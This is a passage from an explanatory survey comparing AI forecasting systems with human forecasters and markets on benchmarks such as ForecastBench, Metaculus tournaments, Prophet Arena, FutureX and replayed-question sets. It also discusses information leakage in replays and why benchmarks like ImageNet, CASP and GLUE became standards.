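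The institute told Dominus that it uses the newer price because systems on the Tournament leaderboard have tools. They can look up the current price before submitting, so it's fair to expect them to match it. The comparison is too strict for a model without web access. Dominus also gives simpler counts, without testing for significance, for the 273 entries on the published leaderboard. Of these, 239 scored no better than the newer price and 204 no better than the older one. So about three-quarters would have done at least as well by copying the older price, which they were given.

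Only two of the 527 did significantly better than the newer price: the superforecasters, with an adjusted score of −0.0173, and Cassi, with −0.0220. Neither result is significant after correcting for the 527 tests. Dominus argues that these two need no correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This argument works for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose for their earlier records, but less well for Cassi, which the institute named because it already topped the same leaderboard.

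Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is 0.0047. The 95% interval for the superforecasters' score runs from −0.0354 to −0.0016, so uncertainty about the human score alone is several times larger than the lead. More AI rounds can't reduce that uncertainty, and at most 33 of the original survey's 90 market questions have yet to resolve.

A forecast can be less accurate than the market and still contain information that the market lacks. For example, if a forecaster notices important news but always overreacts, combining the forecast with the market price might give better predictions than the price alone. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) tested for this in 25 ForecastBench rounds. It predicted outcomes first from the price alone and then from the price and a forecast together, and measured the gain in logarithmic score.

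For AI models, the average gain was about 0.001, or roughly 0.1% more probability on what happened (0.5005 instead of 0.5, for example), and it did not rise between 2024 and 2026. For superforecasters, the gain was about 0.09, or 9% more probability. Vaticinus Research builds forecasting systems itself, and its human figure comes from 23 people in one round. Its AI average consists mainly of standard models that the institute runs with simple prompts. Systems that teams submitted with their own research tools did somewhat better, but Vaticinus calls that evidence fragile. The result therefore applies more to ordinary language models than to a system like Cassi's.

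Good Judgment complained that nobody had examined whether the top systems in 2026 copy the market as GPT-4.5 did. Dominus reports that one anonymous entry in the top 30 was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of its forecasts, and another on 58%. This is some evidence of copying but doesn't prove it, because a good forecaster will often agree with a good market. Superforecasters also had the prices, and one explained a forecast by writing that the market's 36% seemed "about right".

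### Why the superforecasters' index fell

The superforecasters' Brier Index for market questions fell from 80.3 on 9 April 2026 to 75.6 on 10 August, although neither their forecasts nor their adjusted score had changed since 2024. The index fell because the institute adds back the market's average Brier score over all resolved questions, and that average rose by 37% because the market did worse on the newly resolved questions.

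| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' adjusted score | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Market's average Brier score | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Sum | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Superforecasters' Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Index for the market price on the due date | 76.3 | 72.3 |

Dominus worked backwards from the published index to get the April average, but checked the method in August against the institute's figures, and the results agreed closely. The institute's posts also fit the explanation, since Bastani and colleagues confirm that the market's Brier score sets the difficulty of market questions.

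The fall did not help Cassi overtake the superforecasters on market questions, because on any given day the institute adds the same number to everyone's adjusted score, leaving their order unchanged. But the fall does make it misleading to compare scores from different dates. A reader who saw 80.3 in April and 75.6 in August might conclude that superforecasters had got worse.

It also affects comparisons on a single date. In April, Good Judgment wrote that the best AI's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters', based on scores of 0.059 and 0.039. With the August average and the same adjusted scores, the figures would have been 0.079 and 0.060, making the AI's error about a third larger. The gap is about 0.02 in both cases. The adjusted score is a better basis for comparison because these percentages depend on how difficult other people's questions were for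 the market.

Dominus recommends that the institute publish adjusted scores and mark on the leaderboard the score a forecaster would get by copying market prices. The institute had already disclosed most of what the reanalysis uses. Its 2024 paper reports that the top models all had access to market prices. According to Dominus, its methodology paper explains that the institute chose the adjustment so that forecasters rank above the market only if they outperform it. Dominus mainly criticizes people who repeat the July headline without the caveats.

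### The next superforecaster round

The institute planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026, update the dataset questions and add questions that forecasters answer with quantiles, as they do for the epidemic hubs. By early December it had published no results from the new superforecaster round. Good Judgment fears that another one-off survey will "merely reset the clock", and wants a continuing contest in which people can update their forecasts. Hatch has invited the leading AI companies to join such a contest and says none has accepted.

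Even one new round would let the institute compare people with current AI systems on the same questions, instead of linking them through a chain of older models. It would also test whether superforecasters can beat the market again. The evidence that they can comes from 57 questions they answered in July 2024.

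## Metaculus tournaments, live market tests and replayed questions

ForecastBench compares current AI systems with people who answered different questions in 2024. Metaculus avoids this mismatch by having professional forecasters and AI programs answer the same questions at the same time. Two other live tests, Prophet Arena and FutureX, use events that have not happened yet. Prophet Arena compares language models' forecasts with prediction market prices, and FutureX ranks AI agents on new questions every week.

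Live tests can't be scored until the events are decided, so some researchers use replayed questions. They ask a model to forecast questions that have already resolved, as if the outcome were still unknown. Replays can be scored immediately, but information from after the forecast date can leak to the model.

### FutureEval: professionals and bots on the same questions

Metaculus has run tournaments for AI since the third quarter of 2024 and named them FutureEval in February 2026. Anyone may enter a bot, usually a language model with a scaffold that looks up news and submits forecasts. Metaculus offers about $175,000 a year in prizes. Most of the money goes to $50,000 tournaments held every four months. A smaller contest, MiniBench, pays $1,000 every two weeks and gives bot makers faster feedback.

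*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that 173 bots competed in spring 2026, 111 of them from outside Metaculus. Metaculus scored them on 297 questions. Just over half required a probability for a yes-or-no event, and the rest required a number or a choice among several options. Metaculus opened a new question every two hours, day and night, and closed it after 90 minutes, so a person would struggle to do a bot's work by hand.

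Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chose for their records on its site, answered 99 of these questions, selected at random. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The bots answered during the last 90 minutes of the three days, so they had access to news at least as recent as the professionals did.

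Metaculus mainly compares the ten professionals, as a team, with a team of ten bots. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts. Metaculus picks the bots by their scores on questions the professionals did not answer, so a bot that qualified by luck has no advantage.

For each question, the head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

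head-to-head score = 100 × ln(*p*_bots / *p*_professionals)

Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. Suppose the professionals say 80% and the bots say 70%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7/0.8) = −13.4. If it doesn't, the professionals gave the actual outcome 20% and the bots gave it 30%, so the bots score 100 × ln(0.3/0.2) = +40.5. If the true chance is 80%, the bots lose 2.6 points on average. The score is the difference between two logarithmic scores, so it is also proper.

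The table gives the bots' average score in each season with a comparison.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6, implied by the p-value of 0.935 |

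In the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. By spring 2026 the difference was about 1%. The bots' apparent decline in early 2025 may be partly due to a change in the questions. The 2024 tournaments had only yes-or-no questions, and the professionals' lead tends to be larger on other kinds. The 2026 questions also included those other kinds, so the change does not explain why the gap later narrowed.

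Both 2026 results are compatible with a small lead for either people or programs. They are consistent with the Forecasting Research Institute's finding of likely parity on ForecastBench in July, and are in one way better evidence of parity, because the people and the programs forecast the same events.

The professionals look better in the individual rankings. According to Wilson, nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. The team result is more reliable, because comparing many individuals makes it more likely that someone ranks too high or too low by chance.

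Combining bots helps only if the bots are good. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, but larger teams did worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

### Models, scaffolds and a trick with whole numbers

A bot may rank well because of its language model or because of its scaffold. To compare the models alone, Metaculus runs its own bots with a fixed prompt of about 30 lines and, in most cases, the same news search. Each bot makes five forecasts and submits a combination of them. In spring 2026 the bot using GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort scored best, though its lead over several others was too small to be conclusive. In all eight cases where Metaculus ran a model at two levels of reasoning effort, the model scored better at the higher level.

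A fixed-prompt bot won the tournament in the first quarter of 2025, but in spring 2026 the best such bot came 18th. Wilson concludes that scaffolds now add more than they used to. Another possible reason is that outside bot makers could switch to newer models during the season, while Metaculus left its own bots unchanged. Of the ten highest-placed outside bot makers who answered a survey, nine had used GPT-5.4. None of the 33 bot features covered by the survey was significantly linked to performance after correction for the number of features.

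Some bot makers also found a way to gain points without forecasting better. On a numerical question, a forecaster submits a curve showing how likely each value is, and the score depends on the curve's height at the true value. The number of aircraft Airbus delivers in a month, for example, must be a whole number, so a bot can set its curve to zero between whole numbers and draw a tall spike on each one, which Wilson calls a "porcupine distribution".

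If a bot and a professional have the same beliefs, but the bot squeezes its probability into half the width, the bot's curve is twice as high at the true value and it gains 100 × ln 2 = 69 points. Over 99 questions, that one gain would raise the bot's average by 0.7 points, more than half the spring gap. People have to draw their curves by clicking on a screen, so they can't easily do the same.

Metaculus fixed this by converting such questions to a discrete type, in which forecasters assign a probability to each possible count. The Airbus question then had 152 possible answers: the whole numbers from 0 to 150, and "more than 150". Forecasters no longer gain an advantage from spikes at whole numbers, because the question has no values between them.

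Bots also compete directly with the public in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest with about 50 questions per season. People took the first two places in spring 2026, and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer contest on 20 August, when it was still running.

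These rankings depend heavily on which competitors are counted. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a fixed-prompt bot using Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, which puts it in the top 3%. But most of the forecasters it beat had skipped at least a quarter of the questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters, it also came 33rd, which is below the middle.

### Prophet Arena and FutureX

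Prophet Arena comes from a laboratory at the University of Chicago and takes its questions from Kalshi, a prediction market. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark, which adds 20 events every day, such as a basketball championship. Each event contains one or more yes-or-no markets, for example one for each team that might win. A search program collects recent news, and every model gets the same news and market prices, so the test measures how well models use information rather than how well they find it.

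The models give a probability for each market. From these, Prophet Arena calculates the Brier score, the calibration error (how far the stated probabilities are from the rates at which events happen) and the return from betting one dollar on every market according to the forecasts. If a "yes" contract costs 60 cents and the model gives a probability of 65%, the dollar buys 1.67 contracts, which pay $1.67 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't.

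The table shows results for 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | $0.94 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | $0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | $0.91 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | $0.81 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | $0.90 |

GPT-5's advantage over the market in Brier score is half the margin of error on either score. All the forecasters in the table would have lost money, but the betting rule bets on every market, even when the model agrees with the price and has no reason to bet, so the returns do not show what a more selective trader could earn.

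The comparison with the market has other limits. The models saw the market prices, and in a smaller experiment they did best with both prices and news and worst with neither. As on ForecastBench, a model can match the market largely by copying it. Yang and colleagues also left out forecasts from the last three hours before an event resolved, which depend mostly on access to the latest news. This is reasonable when all the models share one search program, but it removes the period in which the market does best. Several models beat the market long before the outcome and fell behind it near the end.

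Sports made up 76% of the events. Yang and colleagues found similar patterns after giving other subjects more weight.

FutureX tests complete agents, including their ability to search the web. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FutureX*, hope it will lead to agents that perform as well as professional human analysts. Agents submit answers on Wednesdays, and questions come in four levels, which *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) describes. Level 1 has a short list of options with one right answer. Level 2 may have several right answers and requires a wide search. Levels 3 and 4 are open-ended, with level 4 covering quantities that change quickly. The harder levels count for more:

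overall score = 10% × *L*₁ + 20% × *L*₂ + 30% × *L*₃ + 40% × *L*₄

An agent that scores 80, 60, 40 and 20 on the four levels gets 40 overall, compared with a plain average of 50.

Forecasters in FutureX give an answer rather than a probability, so the benchmark cannot distinguish justified confidence from overconfidence. Yang and colleagues give the example of an event with a true chance of 60%, to which one forecaster assigns 60% and another 100%. If both have to name the more likely outcome, they give the same answer and are right equally often, but their expected Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.40 respectively.

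A language model could rank differently on Prophet Arena and FutureX because the two tests handle search differently. On Prophet Arena, the model relies on search results it didn't gather itself, while on FutureX a good search program can make up for a weaker model. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) reports that MiroFlow, a general research agent not built specifically for forecasting, led FutureX in late 2025.

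### How answers leak into replayed questions

A developer who changes a prompt has to wait days or weeks for a live test to show whether the change helped, as Chai, Zheng and colleagues point out in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026). By then the next version has to answer different questions. With replayed questions, the developer can test both versions on the same set and compare their scores the same day.

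In a replay, it is hard to keep out everything that people learned after the forecast date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways in which earlier replays failed to do this.

Replaying only questions that have already resolved can give away their answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, and a researcher replays the question in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could not yet have resolved "yes". If a model has the date of the replay, it can work out that the answer is "no" without any record of her death. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another gave away their answers this way. Researchers can avoid the problem by using only questions that would have resolved by the time of the replay whatever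 the outcome.

Questions written afterwards from news reports have a related problem, because journalists mostly report things that happened. One dataset asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought of that question beforehand. The dataset also included altered questions with the opposite answer to balance it, but Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions correctly by using clues in the questions.

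Search engines also leak later information. Most let users limit results to pages from before a certain date, but pages change after publication and the listed dates are often wrong. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo in pages from before October 2024. One result was dated January but mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

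The ranking of search results can leak information about later events, even when every page is correctly dated. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, probably because of what people wrote about it during the pandemic. Removing pages that mention later events would not fix this, since every page in the results could be old.

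Finally, a model may have learned the outcome in training. Developers publish a cut-off date for the training data, but mainly to tell users when answers may be out of date. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cut-off for one version of GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cut-off was November, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. This doesn't prove that the training data ran past October, because the press was already discussing a possible visit that month and the date could have been a guess. Paleka and colleagues consider a model's release date a safer limit.

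Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date does not work reliably. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that models can't dependably tell which parts of their knowledge come from before the date. It proposes breaking a model's reasoning into claims and checking the date of each.

### Two replays with different safeguards

The company FutureSearch built BTF-2 (Bench to the Future 2), released in April 2026, by saving web pages while the questions were still open. FABench, released in October by Raven Labs and Zhejiang University, combines an archive of old news pages with a filtered search of the current web.

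| | BTF-2 | FABench |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,417, first asked in October 2025 | 287, set as of 1 July 2026 |
| What agents can search | About 10,100 saved pages per question | 20.1 million saved news pages, 684 old versions of Wikipedia articles and filtered web pages |
| Main risk of leaks | Google's current ranking affects the order of results | The filter may miss later information, and some models may have trained on later data |
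| Brier score for giving every question the set's overall "yes" rate | About 0.20 | About 0.24 |
| Best standard agent | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.131 | GPT-6 Astra, 0.173 |

FABench publishes its scores on the Brier Index, and the table converts them to Brier scores. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.6 answered different questions, so GPT-6 Astra's worse score does not show that it is the worse forecaster.

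In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (2026), Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues used BTF-2 to find out why some agents forecast better than others. When the agents did their own research, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.131 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.143 (lower is better). When both models worked from the same research summaries and could not search further, Gemini scored 0.141 and Claude 0.153. Claude's lead therefore seems to come from finding better information rather than judging it better. A live tournament in which every bot does its own research can't separate these two skills.

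The researchers also built a forecaster that combined several runs and corrected for known biases. It scored 0.119, against 0.130 for Claude on the same 1,367 questions. They acknowledge they may have overfitted it to BTF-2, so its lead needs to be confirmed on new questions.

Human experts then examined 130 of Claude's worst forecasts and found serious reasoning errors in only 24. In one case, Brazil's lower house had repeatedly put off a vote on a recycling bill, and Claude gave the bill a 30% chance of passing by the end of 2025. Claude had not considered that Brazil was about to host the United Nations climate summit and would want progress to show there. The house passed the bill 12 days before the summit opened.

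Saving the pages in advance keeps later text out of BTF-2, but the search tool ranks its results with a live Google search before dropping pages that are not in the collection. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of ranking leak for "wuhan". Agents scored better with the saved pages than earlier agents had with the live web, which Liptay and colleagues see as support for their method. A leak would also raise scores, though, so this result cannot rule one out.

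FABench ranks its archived pages using only documents from before the forecast date. For pages from today's web, a language model that is given neither the question nor the answer checks the text for anything from after that date. Chai and colleagues' system instead filters pages with a program that is given the answer, and in one case it withheld a legitimate forecast of an award nomination because the forecast had turned out right.

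Wang and colleagues tested the filter in two ways. They had it check 3,087 pages again with more reasoning effort, and the second check found later information in 14 pages that the first had let through. They also compared agents that used only the archive with agents that used only the filtered web. The archive can't contain later text, and it alone gave about four-fifths of the improvement that agents got from all their research. No model scored more than 1.5 index points higher with the web than with the archive. That difference also includes legitimate information that the archive lacked, so leaks through the filter are probably small.

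The evidence about training data is weaker. Seven of the eight models that could search were released after 1 July 2026, so FABench does not meet the stricter standard of using only models released before the forecast date. Wang and colleagues rely instead on training cut-off dates, some of which they had to estimate. They also report that without any research the best model scored only 55 on the index, 5 points more than always answering 50%. That low score makes it unlikely that a model had learned most of the answers in training, but it could have learned a few.

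The answer is also "yes" more often on FABench, for 62% of questions compared with about 30% on Metaculus. Some of the programs that wrote FABench's questions could see how events had turned out, so they may have favoured things that happened. Other possible explanations include the thresholds in questions about economic figures, which were set in advance by fixed rules. An agent that tends to answer "yes" would have an advantage on FABench and a disadvantage on Metaculus.

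Research improved every model's average score but did not improve every forecast. Industry forecasts put the opening weekend of Disney's live-action *Moana* above $56.6 million, so the agents gave that outcome probabilities of 72% to 99%. The film earned $43.1 million. On 76 questions, about a quarter of the total, the models on average did worse than a constant forecast of 50%, both with and without research.

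### Questions written by programs

Both replays depend on programs that write questions. Writing questions carefully by hand is slow, and templates like ForecastBench's produce many similar questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that produced BTF-2's questions.

The system started with 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles. For each one, an agent searched the web and suggested up to seven questions, and a second agent added exact rules for resolving them. Other agents then judged whether each question was worth asking, whether its wording was clear and whether a program could find the answer. The system kept only questions with top marks on all three and removed duplicates, which left 1,499 of 14,073 drafts.

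Several months later, three copies of an agent using Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers. They disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 decided those. To check the results, a human expert resolved 100 randomly chosen questions.

| | Bosse and colleagues' estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Questions too flawed to resolve, or whose source published no data | 3.9% | 1.1% to 8.4% |
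| Wrong resolutions | 4.9% | 1.6% to 9.8% |

Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions, so the automated ones seem at least as good in this respect. Forecasting experts accepted 75% of a sample of 149 automated questions, called 17% trivial or dull and rejected 8% as flawed.

A wrong resolution worsens the Brier score of a correct 90% forecast from 0.01 to 0.81. In the expert's sample, two of the 100 questions had the wrong yes-or-no answer. That error rate would add about 0.016 to the average score of a forecaster whose 90% forecasts were all correct, more than the gap between Claude and Gemini on BTF-2. Most of this error affects all competitors alike, but it worsens the scores of confident ones more. BTF-2 dropped questions that seemed likely to have wrong answers.

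The hardest task for programs is confirming that something obscure did not happen. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuelan names to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents found no news of it and wrongly resolved the question as "no", when they should have searched the list itself. The expert took an average of 13 minutes to check each question by hand. At that rate, checking all 1,499 would take about 325 hours, so organisers could more easily check a random sample and the questions on which the agents disagree.

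### What live and replayed tests can establish

Replayed tests are best for comparing versions of an AI system and finding which part made the difference. They can use many more questions than a panel of professionals could answer in a season, so they can detect smaller differences. Liptay and colleagues estimate that BTF-2 can detect differences in Brier score as small as 0.004.

That precision applies only to the period the questions come from. The questions in FABench's first set all have the same forecast date, and BTF-2 covers less than three months, with diplomacy over the war in Gaza the subject of 121 of its original 1,499 questions. Paleka and colleagues describe how a competitor could exploit related questions by betting that one party will win an election and making every related forecast fit. If that party wins, the competitor may top the ranking without forecasting any better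 than its rivals. This can happen in a live test too, but repeating a tournament over several seasons makes such luck easier to spot.

Replayed questions also stop being useful tests once models have learned about the events in training. Claude Opus 4.7 has a training cut-off of January 2026, and Liptay and colleagues noticed that it seemed to know things from after October 2025, so BTF-2 was already unsuitable for that model on the benchmark's release. FABench's creators can build a new question set for a later date without having saved pages for each question in advance, and they plan a leaderboard with questions newer than the models' training data.

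Live tests show better than replayed questions whether a system can forecast the future, because neither its training data nor its search results can contain the outcome. They are also the only fair way to collect new human forecasts, since superforecasters asked in December about events of the previous July would already know what happened.

Replays have to use forecasts that people made at the time. FABench uses Polymarket prices for 54 of its questions, and six of the eight models scored between 1.8 index points below the market and 2.7 above it. But half of the markets for the 33 questions taken directly from Polymarket had total trading of about $10,000 or less, so their prices may reflect the views of only a few people. For most of the other 21, the market's rules for settling the question differed slightly from FABench's. A replay could compare AI with skilled forecasters only if someone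 recorded the forecasters' answers before the events took place.

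## Why some benchmarks became standards, and how much progress they caused

Forecasters have several live and replayed tests, but no single test that everyone reports. The fields of image recognition, protein structure and language each settled on one for a time. The table compares their tests with two that left no lasting standard: the Netflix Prize, as Orr and Kang describe it, and the punch cards of handwriting that Bill Highleyman shared in the 1960s.

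| | ImageNet contest | CASP | GLUE | Netflix Prize | Highleyman's cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty at launch | Best entry wrong on 28% of images | Predictions for the hardest proteins essentially random | Best program at 70, people at 87 | Winning took nearly three years | Bledsoe's tuned program wrong on about 60% |
| Cost of entry | Free data, but heavy computing from 2012 | Free, with up to two weeks of work per protein | Free, and one model could do all nine tasks | Open to anyone | Copying and postage |
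| Hidden answers | Yes | Yes | Yes, but some had once been public | Yes | No |
| Neutral referee | University researchers | Independent assessors | Automatic server | Netflix itself | None |
| Headline number | Top-5 error | GDT_TS, among others | Average over nine tasks | Accuracy of predicted ratings | Error rate |
| Recurring event | Yearly, 2010 to 2017 | Every two years since 1994 | No | No | No |
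| Own training data | 1.28 million images | None | 634 to 393,000 examples per task | 100 million ratings | 1,800 characters |
| Renewal when solved | None | New proteins each round, new categories | One successor, SuperGLUE | None | None |
| Funding | Public grants and technology companies | Mainly a US government grant | Donors and companies, for SuperGLUE | Netflix, including a $1 million prize | Bell Labs, Highleyman's employer |

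ImageNet, CASP and GLUE were all hard at first and open to anyone, and competitors couldn't look up the answers. Someone other than the competitors scored the entries, and outsiders could understand the main score. The three differed in other ways. GLUE had no regular event, and CASP offered no training data. Only CASP kept replacing its questions, which helps explain why it is still running after 32 years. On GLUE, by contrast, a program passed the human score within 15 months.

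The Netflix Prize had nearly all of these shared features but did not become a standard. It drew more than 50,000 participants from 186 countries, but it tested one company's problem and ended when a team won. Highleyman's cards had no hidden answers and no referee, and nobody maintained them after he left the field.

A benchmark can also become a standard partly because a famous result was obtained on it, and after that it is hard to replace. Orr and Kang describe how a team may pick a dataset because it is convenient. If the team's program does well, later teams have to use the same dataset to show that theirs is better. Dehghani and colleagues also point to the habits of peer reviewers and to where the field invests its resources.

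### Most benchmarks are hardly used

Drawing lessons from three successes is risky, because forgotten benchmarks may have had the same features. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, studied 3,765 vision and language benchmarks listed on Papers with Code. Only 1,935, or 51%, had results from three or more dates. This figure may overstate disuse, because the site had only about a third of the record-setting results that the team estimated to exist. It also leaves out every benchmark for which the site had no results, which could make it understate disuse.

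Ott and colleagues also sorted 1,079 series of record scores by shape. In 460 the scores rose fairly steadily, in 378 they came close to their final level early and then hardly moved, and in 241 they stayed flat for a long time before a sudden jump. A series may be flat because the benchmark is saturated, or because researchers lost interest or ran out of ideas.

The team compared 20 widely used datasets with 20 little-used ones, all with first results in 2018, to find out what makes a dataset popular. Seven of the popular datasets had their own leaderboard, and none of the unpopular ones did. Popular datasets also tended to cover more tasks, and their creators more often worked at a leading university or company. Two of the popular datasets and three of the unpopular ones had started as part of a competition. Because the team tested seven attributes on just 40 datasets, only the leaderboard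 result is clearly more than chance. Even so, a dataset could become popular without its own leaderboard, as 13 of the 20 did.

AI companies now choose their own mix of tests when they announce a model. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5% in only one release. The most popular, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. Developers had helped create 36 of the benchmarks they used to report their own models' results.

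Developers seem willing to cite a benchmark despite its known flaws. In July 2025 a review of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, estimated that published evidence contradicted the answers to 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60% of the announcements that cited the exam came after that review.

Research papers, by contrast, have relied more and more on a few datasets. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality:

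*G* = *n*/(*n* − 1) × Σ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n* Σ *x*ᵢ)

where *n* is the number of datasets that researchers use for a task, *x*ᵢ is the number of times they use dataset *i*, and the first sum runs over all pairs, counting each pair in both orders. The result is 0 if researchers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. Four datasets with 70, 10, 10 and 10 uses would give that figure. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015, though less in language research.

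Twelve institutions introduced the datasets behind more than half of 43,140 recorded uses. The count left out CIFAR, a popular pair of image datasets, because the publication database did not include the dissertation that introduced it. Including CIFAR would have reduced the number of institutions to seven.

Researchers also borrow datasets from other tasks. In half of the computer vision fields, at least 71.9% of the papers that used a dataset used a borrowed one, compared with less than 27.4% in half of the language fields. Only 7.49% of papers on generating images used a dataset made for that task.

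Some concentration is necessary, because researchers can't compare results if everyone uses a different test, but too much risks letting a few institutions decide which problems the field works on. In AIhub's interview *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Koch stressed that the study had measured this risk and had not shown that any harm occurred. He added that calling for more datasets would not be enough, since researchers already create new ones and then don't use them.

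### Three rival explanations for progress

*State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025) quotes the statistician David Donoho's claim that machine learning has succeeded in essentially those fields where researchers applied the common task framework systematically. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that the framework caused the success, because funders and researchers may prefer to build shared tests for problems that are ready to be solved.

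Some fields have also had shared datasets and rising scores without much real progress. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 107 survey papers on evaluation. In recommender systems, the field of the Netflix Prize, a well-tuned older method beat all the newer ones in the comparisons it cites. In document search, a method from 2004 beat every neural network developed up to 2019. A common reason is that researchers tune their own method carefully but not the older ones they compare it with.

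Of the three benchmarks, the case for having caused progress is strongest for ImageNet, because it also supplied the training data. AlexNet had 60 million adjustable numbers, or about 47 for each training image. PASCAL VOC, the leading test before ImageNet, had fewer than 20,000 images. If AlexNet had been trained on those, it would have had over 3,000 adjustable numbers per image and would have been far more likely to memorise the images.

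AlexNet probably could not have won in 2012 without ImageNet's images, a basic design that was by then about two decades old, and graphics processors that made it practical to train such a large network on so many images. The images alone were not enough, since the contest had already run twice without a breakthrough. But the design and the processors did not depend on ImageNet, so another large image collection might have led to a similar result later.

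CASP supplied hardly any data. Its first sixteen rounds used about 1,300 proteins, whereas AlphaFold2 learned from the structures that laboratories around the world had deposited in the Protein Data Bank. Progress also stalled for eight rounds, from 2002 to 2016, so holding a contest was not enough to produce it. DeepMind could probably have built AlphaFold2 without CASP, but not without the Protein Data Bank. Without CASP, though, it would have found it much harder to convince biologists that the program worked.

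GLUE has the weakest claim to have caused progress. BERT learned mostly from ordinary text, not from GLUE's examples, and GPT had already used much the same approach. Language models also kept improving after they passed the human scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE, when neither suite could still measure the improvement well. GLUE probably helped mainly by making the new approach easy to demonstrate.

### Directing effort, settling disputes and attracting newcomers

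Besides supplying data, a benchmark can direct researchers' effort, settle their disputes, and bring in money and new people. GLUE clearly directed effort. All the most-cited papers on improving models like BERT reported GLUE results, so a method that didn't help on GLUE had little chance of being noticed. That influence isn't always useful, as when several teams put work into the tiny WNLI task.

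The evidence that benchmarks settle disputes is stronger. AlexNet's lead of almost ten points was hard to dismiss, and so was AlphaFold2's success with a protein whose structure nobody knew. According to Koch, perhaps five graduate students can judge a paper in detail by reading it and its code, but everyone else can see what the paper achieved from its benchmark score. He thinks this helped the field grow quickly, because researchers could rely less on the slow processes of peer review and reaching theoretical agreement.

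Campolo adds that distrust from outsiders often leads people to accept numerical tests. He cites a historian's account of the US Army Corps of Engineers, which adopted cost-benefit analysis under political pressure. Speech researchers were in a similar position in the 1980s, after Pierce's attacks on their field. But a fair test doesn't settle a dispute if the losing side ignores it. Theoretical econometricians, for example, largely ignored the M competitions.

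How much money and talent a benchmark attracts is hard to tell, because both tend to follow success. ImageNet's contest stayed small until AlexNet won, so that result seems to have attracted more people than the contest itself did. DeepMind entered CASP in 2018, after better contact maps had already restarted progress in the field. In speech recognition, DARPA introduced funding and tests together, so their effects are hard to separate. But Orr and Kang report that some laboratories took part without DARPA funding, so the tests had some appeal of their own.

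### ImageNot: would another dataset have done as well?

In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested whether ImageNet's particular pictures mattered. They built a dataset of about the same size, with 1,000 categories of 1,000 pictures each, but made it as different as they could in other ways. They used none of ImageNet's categories. A program searched billions of captioned pictures from the web and chose those whose captions best matched each category's definition, and nobody checked the labels by hand.

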